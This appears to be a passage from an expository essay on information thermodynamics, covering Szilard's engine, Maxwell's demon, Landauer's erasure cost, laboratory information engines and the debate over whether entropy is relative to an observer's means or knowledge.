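The belief makes no difference in any row. Whether an echo appears depends on the correlations in the sample and on the pulse. The experimenter doesn't need to know when the first pulse occurred either, because the echo follows the second pulse after the same interval that separated the two pulses. Extracting work from the echo requires good timing, but an automatic timer can provide it.

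The spin echo favours the view that thermodynamic entropy is relative to an experimenter's means over the view that it measures what somebody believes. The lower entropy is the right one for an experimenter with a pulse generator, even if he thinks the spins are fully disordered. If the equipment responds only to the total magnetization and can't reverse the spreading, the higher value correctly describes what it can do, however much its owner knows about the first pulse. Means and beliefs are easy to separate here because the same pulse works whatever the individual spins are doing, so nobody has to measure them first.

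## A one-molecule engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard described an engine that, unlike the spin echo, depends on a measurement. Before each stroke, the operator has to find out one fact about one molecule and use it to make the engine turn heat into work.

### What one bit is worth

*Information Thermodynamics* (Sagawa and Ueda, 2011) describes Szilard's cycle. A single molecule moves in a box that a heat bath keeps at temperature T. The operator slides a wall into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule in the left or right half with equal probability, and then finds out which half it is in. The wall now serves as a piston. The molecule slowly pushes it across the empty half, and the piston lifts a weight. The molecule then has the whole box again, and the cycle can start over.

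A gas of one molecule in a volume V has an average pressure of kT/V. As its volume doubles from V₀/2 to V₀, it does the work

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, each cycle yields 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, so lifting a gram by a millimetre would take more than three thousand trillion cycles. The energy comes from the bath as heat, and each cycle lowers the bath's entropy by k ln 2, or one bit in physical units.

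The operator needs the bit to know which way the piston should move. Suppose the detector gets the side wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the operator trusted it completely and drove the piston all the way across, a wrong reading would mean squeezing the molecule into zero volume, which takes unlimited work. It is better to stop the piston when the side indicated by the detector fills 90 per cent of the box. Nine times in ten, the molecule's space then grows from 50 to 90 per cent of the box, which yields kT ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 kT, of work. One time in ten, it shrinks from 50 to 10 per cent, which takes 1.61 kT. The operator gains 0.37 kT on average.

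Sagawa and Ueda explain that no procedure can do better. The average work is at most kT times the information, in nats, that the reading shares with the molecule's side. The reading from the camera that misread a coin one time in ten shared 0.53 bits with the coin, which is the same 0.37 nats.

An operator who is wrong about the detector gets less:

| Error rate the operator assumes | Share of the box at which the piston stops | Average work (kT) |
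|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% (correct) | 90% | 0.37 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0015 |
| 0 | 100% | unlimited loss |

As with the loaded die, the loss from the wrong belief is the relative entropy, here multiplied by kT. The operator's confidence affects the work because it determines where the piston stops. But no degree of confidence can raise the yield above 0.37 kT, because the limit depends on how often the detector is right.

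### The demon and its memory

Szilard simplified an idea Maxwell had in 1867. Maxwell imagined two chambers of gas at the same temperature, separated by a wall with a tiny door. A "very observant and neat-fingered being" opens the door to let fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One chamber warms up and the other cools, and an engine could run on the temperature difference. Clausius objected in 1877 that his laws concern heat, which involves immense numbers of molecules, and that what happens when a demon sorts them one by one is no longer an effect of heat.

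Szilard's engine makes the problem harder to dismiss because it completes a cycle. The molecule ends as it began, but heat from a single bath has turned into work. Szilard thought that the measurement must create at least as much entropy as the bath loses. *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (Koski, Maisi and colleagues, 2014) gives the modern view that it need not, because a measurement can in principle reversibly copy which side the molecule is on into a blank memory.

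The cost comes later. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that resetting a memory cell that may hold either a 0 or a 1 releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, and Charles Bennett applied this to the demon. *Capturing the Demon* tells the resulting story in three moves: recording the molecule's position, extracting work as the gas expands, and returning that work to the bath as heat when the demon resets its memory. (The full title is *Capturing the Demon in Szilard's Engine* (2025).) In bits, and averaged over many cycles, the entropies are as follows:

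| Stage | Molecule's side | Memory | Both together | Change in the bath | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall in, memory blank | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Side recorded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Piston at the far end | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Memory reset | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows differ because the record shows where the molecule is before the expansion but not afterwards. The total stays at 1 bit, so a perfect engine produces no net work, and any real engine uses more work than it produces.

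### Does resetting have to cost anything?

Robertson and Prunkl write that Landauer's principle is gospel for part of the physics community and heresy for some philosophers. They agree with the philosophers John Earman and John Norton that some proofs of the principle rely on very specific mechanisms and so can't establish it for every possible memory.

A theorem that Myrvold traces to Gibbs avoids this fault. Suppose a system starts out uncorrelated with a heat bath, and the bath has Gibbs's canonical distribution. By Liouville's theorem, their joint entropy stays constant, and any correlations that form between them can only raise the sum of their separate entropies. If the system's entropy falls by k ln 2, the bath's must therefore rise by at least k ln 2, which takes at least kT ln 2 of heat on average for a bath with this distribution. The proof requires only laws of motion that preserve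 phase volume and a bath that has no record of the memory's past, so it doesn't depend on how the memory works.

Norton has another objection, which this theorem doesn't answer. A real memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a barrier keeps it from changing. Proofs of the principle give the cell an entropy of k ln 2 because it could have held either value, as if it were switching between the two. The same dispute arises over a single piece of glass, whose atoms have one fixed arrangement.

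Here the dispute makes little difference to the heat. A device that resets cells without reading them must work whether a cell holds a 0 or a 1, so it must bring two regions of phase space into one. Liouville's theorem then requires the surroundings to take up the difference in volume. If the cell already holds a 0, one can say that the entropy arises when the device lowers the barrier and lets the cell wander between the two states. This wastes a chance to extract work, like removing Szilard's wall when the molecule is known to be on the left. On both accounts, the bath receives kT ln 2 of heat. Someone who knows that the cell holds a 0 could leave it alone and release no heat, but that knowledge is then stored in another memory.

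Norton also argues that random molecular motion prevents any step at this scale from being perfectly reversible. If so, a real engine dissipates more heat than Landauer's minimum, which would not help the demon violate the second law.

### Engines in the laboratory

The first working version used two joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, pinned to a glass surface so they could only rotate. In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) applied an electric field that acted on the beads like a spiral staircase, with steps about as high as the energy of thermal motion. Left alone, the beads jiggled down the steps. A camera recorded their angle every 44 milliseconds. If they had happened to jiggle upward into a chosen region, a computer shifted the staircase so that they settled on the next step up.

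The camera found the beads in that region 5.9 per cent of the time, so each reading gave 0.22 nats of information. When the computer responded within 1.1 milliseconds, the beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the field supplied as work, which is 28 per cent of the limit. When it responded too late, the beads went down the stairs. The readings were just as accurate, but the beads had moved by the time the computer used them. The computer used far more energy than the beads gained.

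In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the other half of the argument, which concerns the energy needed to reset the memory. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the experiment more fully. A laser that switched rapidly between two positions held a glass bead, 2 thousandths of a millimetre across, in one of two wells. The bead represented 0 when it was in the left well and 1 when it was in the right. To reset the memory, the researchers lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT, dragged the bead gently to the left with a flow of water, and raised the barrier again.

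Slower resets released less heat. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.72 kT for very slow resets, close to Landauer's minimum of 0.693 kT. The 0.72 kT figure includes only the runs in which the bead ended up in the correct well. In one series with a very weak force, the reset worked only about 80 per cent of the time. The heat released in that series averaged 0.26 kT over all runs, above the minimum of 0.19 kT for a reset that unreliable.

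Some individual runs released less heat than Landauer's minimum, and a few absorbed heat. Szilard had expected such exceptions. He compared nature to a casino, where a gambler can win occasionally but has no system that guarantees a profit.

Koski and colleagues came closest to Szilard's own cycle. In place of the box they had two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 kelvin, with one extra electron that could hop from one island to the other. Their cycle ran as follows:

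1. They set a voltage at which the electron was equally likely to be on either island.
2. A detector registered which island it was on.
3. A quick change of voltage trapped it there.
4. They slowly returned the voltage to its starting value. On the way, heat from the surrounding metal helped the electron to hop again, which reduced the work the voltage source had to supply.

Over 2,944 cycles the engine delivered an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 of work per cycle. The successful cycles averaged 0.9 kT ln 2, but in a few the voltage trapped the wrong state, and those cycles consumed work. Without the detector, half the cycles would have failed, and the engine would have consumed an average of 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle. These figures imply that about 3 per cent of the actual cycles failed, and that each failure consumed roughly 4 kT ln 2.

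A more recent engine, described in *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (Goerlich, Pollack and colleagues, 2025), used eight glass beads held in a square box of laser light 0.016 millimetres wide. Whenever a strip along one wall is empty, the wall can move inward without pushing on any beads. The researchers examined six stages of this compression separately and calculated that halving the box stores 7.26 kT. When they removed a wall of the compressed box, the escaping beads pushed a larger bead aside and did 3.16 kT of work on it.

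Their engine also poses a choice about what to measure. A narrow strip is nearly always empty, but moving the wall across it stores very little. A wide one stores more and is hardly ever empty. If the strip is empty with probability p, the average energy stored per look is −kT p ln p, whatever the density of the beads. The best choice is p = 1/e, or about 37 per cent, which gives kT/e. (That this is again 0.37 kT is a coincidence.)

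*Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (Wei, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine whose working substance is a single calcium ion. A quantum measurement can change the energy of what it measures, and in this engine measurement replaces the hot bath as the energy source. The engine reached an efficiency of 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the conventional cycle it resembles. The 59 per cent figure accounts for the energy needed to reset the controller's memory, but Wei and colleagues calculated that energy and didn't carry out the reset. They also had to prepare the ion again after reading it, because the reading heated it.

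None of these experiments measured both the work gained from a record and the work needed to clear it in the same device. The evidence for the complete balance therefore combines separate measurements of the two with the theorem about phase volume. This evidence is strong, since both measurements came out close to kT ln 2.

### Counting the memory

If the demon's memory belongs in the calculation, an observer's uncertainty may also be a physical entropy. Hwang (2008), in *A Coherent View on Entropy*, starts from a puzzle about a fully mixed gas. Someone who knew the position and velocity of every molecule would have no uncertainty, and could in principle line up the molecules' motions and turn all the heat into work. Yet the gas has the same large Boltzmann entropy as any other mixed gas. Hwang proposes that the informational entropy of a system is the physical entropy of the system and the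 observer's memory together. This entropy is lower when the memory matches the gas, because the pair then has fewer possible states.

Hwang tests this on n two-state particles and n memory cells. If every cell matches its particle, the pair has 2ⁿ possible states and so n bits of entropy, while the observer's uncertainty is 0. If the cells are unrelated to the particles, the pair has 2n bits and the uncertainty is n. The proposed equation is therefore wrong by n bits in both cases, and only the changes agree, as Hwang's own comparison shows. The surplus is the entropy of the memory. Subtracting it gives a formula that works, which is the conditional entropy in another form:

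H(system | memory) = H(system and memory) − H(memory)

In Szilard's engine this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits once the memory holds the molecule's side, and 2 − 1 = 1 bit after the expansion. The observer's uncertainty thus becomes a physical fact about the molecule, the memory and how they are correlated. This works for an observer who reads the memory correctly, but it leaves out mistaken beliefs. A detector that is always wrong still shares a full bit of information with the molecule, so an operator who reverses its readings can extract kT ln 2 of work, but one who trusts them sets up the engine for the wrong side and doesn't get that work.

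del Rio, Åberg and colleagues (2010), in *The thermodynamic meaning of negative entropy*, relate this conditional entropy to work. They consider the task of bringing a system to a standard state, which they call erasing it, and show that an observer can do it at an average cost of

W = H(system | memory) × kT ln 2

with the entropy in bits. Take a spin that may point up or down with equal energy, and let "down" be the standard state. Alice has a record of the spin's direction. If it says "up", she flips the spin, which costs nothing. Bob has no record. He puts the spin in contact with a heat bath and slowly raises the energy of "up" until the spin is practically never in that state. At the energy E, "up" has the probability 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)), and each small increase dE costs that probability times dE. Adding up the increases gives kT ln 2.

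Their third observer, Quasimodo, has a memory entangled with the spin. Two entangled spins can have zero entropy as a pair even though each has 1 bit on its own, so for him the formula gives 0 − 1 = −1.

| Observer | Spin and memory together (bits) | Memory alone (bits) | Difference (bits) | Cost of erasing the spin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, blank memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | kT ln 2 |
| Alice, accurate record | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
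| Quasimodo, entangled memory | 0 | 1 | −1 | −kT ln 2 |

A negative work requirement means that Quasimodo gains work. Because the state of the pair is completely specified, he can run Bob's procedure in reverse on both spins and draw 2 kT ln 2 from the bath, which leaves both spins random. He then erases the first spin as Bob does, using kT ln 2, and keeps the remaining kT ln 2. His half of the pair still looks random on its own, so the rest of his memory is unaffected.

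The second law still holds because the erasure uses up the entanglement. The entropy of the pair has risen from 0 to 1 bit, which offsets the bit that the bath has lost, and Quasimodo can't repeat the process. The formula describes averages over many erasures. For a single erasure, del Rio and colleagues add a safety margin to their bound, which is about 20 kT ln 2 for a 3 per cent chance of failure.

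Del Rio and colleagues reconcile these differences between observers with the entropy in a chemist's table by defining a "standard observer", who has access to a fixed set of large-scale quantities and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. The table gives the entropy for that observer.

### What an agent can lay hold of

Bob and Alice have the same equipment. In an appendix, del Rio and colleagues allow every observer to apply any reversible quantum operation to the system and the memory, move their energy levels, and connect them to a heat bath or a battery. The work required differs only because Bob's and Alice's memories differ. In the spin echo, the difference came from having a pulse generator, whatever its owner believed. An account of entropy in terms of what agents can do has to cover differences in both memory and equipment.

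Maxwell's own account includes both knowledge and means, since his demon is observant as well as neat-fingered. In the passage on dissipated energy, he compares molecular motion to a memorandum book. If the writing is neat, the book doesn't look confused to its owner, who understands it, or to someone who can't read, but it does to anyone else who can read. Similarly, he writes, the idea of dissipated energy wouldn't occur to a being who could use none of nature's energies, or to one who could trace each molecule's path and "seize it at the right moment". Only beings in between would think of it. The second being needs both the knowledge gained by tracing molecules and the means to seize them.

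Myrvold's definition of entropy relative to a class of manipulations also covers both cases. Suppose a molecule is trapped in an unknown half of Szilard's box. If the class contains only pistons whose motion doesn't depend on the molecule's side, the trapped molecule can yield no more work than one in a box without a partition. If we add an operation that copies the side into a blank memory cell and moves the piston accordingly, the molecule and the cell together can take in kT ln 2 of heat. In this definition, a memory correlated with the system is one of the available means of manipulating it.

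This definition separates two kinds of demon, a distinction Myrvold adapts from the philosopher David Wallace. One kind lowers an entropy defined for some class of manipulations by doing something outside that class. The experimenters with the beads and the electron are demons of this kind. The other kind would exceed the maximum efficiency of heat engines over a full cycle that also returns the demon to its initial state. The theorem about phase volume rules out this second kind for any manipulations that obey the known laws of motion, however delicate.

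Maxwell thought that only our clumsiness kept us from doing what the demon does. Robertson and Prunkl point out that experimenters can now handle single molecules, yet the maximum efficiency of engines hasn't changed. They add that if Landauer's principle were false in a way that mattered, we could use this to solve the energy crisis, and nobody is trying to. The lack of attempts is better evidence of what physicists believe than of what is true, but the point about efficiency is a good one. The limit on engines, once it includes the memory, doesn't depend on the means available to us, even though what counts as work does.

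In quantum physics, researchers now state the means explicitly. Robertson and Prunkl describe three ingredients of a "resource theory": free states, such as anything in equilibrium with the surroundings; a list of allowed operations; and resources, which are states that nobody can make from the free ones with those operations. For some natural choices of free states and operations, a quantum version of the second law follows as a theorem.

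On this view, a memory cell with a random record takes no work to produce, because the surroundings will randomise any cell. A blank cell is a resource, and Szilard's engine uses up one per cycle. One could therefore say that the engine runs on blank memory and that the information only determines which way the piston moves. A gigabyte of blank memory would yield about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules of work at room temperature.

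### As relative as a reference frame

Faist and Renner (2017), in *Fundamental work cost of quantum processes*, formulate thermodynamics in a way that applies at any level of knowledge and is "inherently relative to the observer". Robertson and Prunkl also quote Faist and Renner's remark that the framework "naturally treats thermodynamics as a subjective theory". Robertson and Prunkl accept the relativity but reject the label "subjective theory".

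The case that entropy is subjective can draw on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a quantity is more objective the less it changes from one perspective to another. His model was special relativity. Observers in relative motion disagree about the time and distance between two events but agree on the spacetime interval, which combines the two. By Nozick's standard, the interval is more objective than the time. An entropy that depends on an agent's resources varies from agent to agent, so it would also count as less objective.

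Robertson and Prunkl reply that this standard gives the wrong result even in relativity. The time between two events depends on the frame, but all observers agree on its value in any given frame. The time and distance in a specified frame convey the same facts as the interval. They conclude that frame-dependent quantities are less fundamental, not less objective. Thermodynamics isn't a fundamental theory, and nobody distrusts its results for that reason.

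Most of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word. Faist and Renner compare their framework to special relativity and give a mathematical rule for converting one observer's description into another's, which would be pointless if each description were a private opinion. In the sense used here, their entropies are relative, and they are also objective wherever the probabilities are. In Szilard's engine, the relevant probability is how often the detector errs, and an operator who misjudges that error rate will find out from how the weight moves.

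The comparison with reference frames has a limit. We can convert a velocity from the train's frame to the ground's and back again. Alice can work out Bob's description of the spin by ignoring her record, but Bob can't work out what the record says from his. Some thermodynamic perspectives, like Alice's, therefore contain more information than others, which is never true of frames in uniform motion. This gives some support to Nozick's ranking, but it doesn't make Bob's figure a mistake, because kT ln 2 is the work he will need to do to erase the spin.

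### Does anyone have to know?

Szilard's engine is the best example of knowledge with a physical value, so it is a good test of whether that value belongs to the knowledge. If a detector controls the piston directly, the weight still rises even though nobody ever sees the reading, as it did when a computer controlled the beads. The weight doesn't rise if someone can see the molecule through a window but can't reach the piston.

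The engine can also work without a detector or any measurement. If a weight hangs on each side, with pulleys arranged so that one rises whichever way the piston moves, the engine still delivers kT ln 2 of work. But the piston finishes at the left or right end, depending on where the molecule was, and whoever runs the next cycle has to return it to its starting position without knowing which end it is at. The piston's position now serves as the memory, and resetting it takes kT ln 2 of work.

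Bérut and colleagues faced this question in their experiment. The theory assumes that the memory is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, but they found it more convenient to start each run with the bead in a known well. They note that this doesn't matter, because the procedure never used that knowledge and was the same for both wells. In half the runs, the bead started in the well where it was supposed to end. An experimenter who used the knowledge could have left the bead alone in those runs and released no heat.

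So in these engines knowledge affects the work only when something physical, such as a human brain, stores it and an operation depends on it. A follower of Jaynes can fairly reply that someone still has to reason about probabilities to build a good engine, for instance to decide that the piston should stop at 90 per cent. But trial and error could find the same setting. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, arose without anyone reasoning about its design, and Goerlich and colleagues report that some researchers interpret it as a demon of this kind.

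A stored record may determine which side a molecule is on and still be useless to its owner. Suppose each molecule in 8 million of Szilard's boxes is on the left or the right according to the keystream that a 128-bit key produces. Someone who has an English message encrypted with that keystream has enough evidence to determine the key, so the conditional entropy of all the molecules' sides is practically zero. According to the formula, this person can extract 8 million times kT ln 2 of work. But the formula allows every reversible operation, including calculations that would take billions of years. An engineer with an ordinary computer can't find the key, and so can't extract any more work than if the molecules were on random sides.
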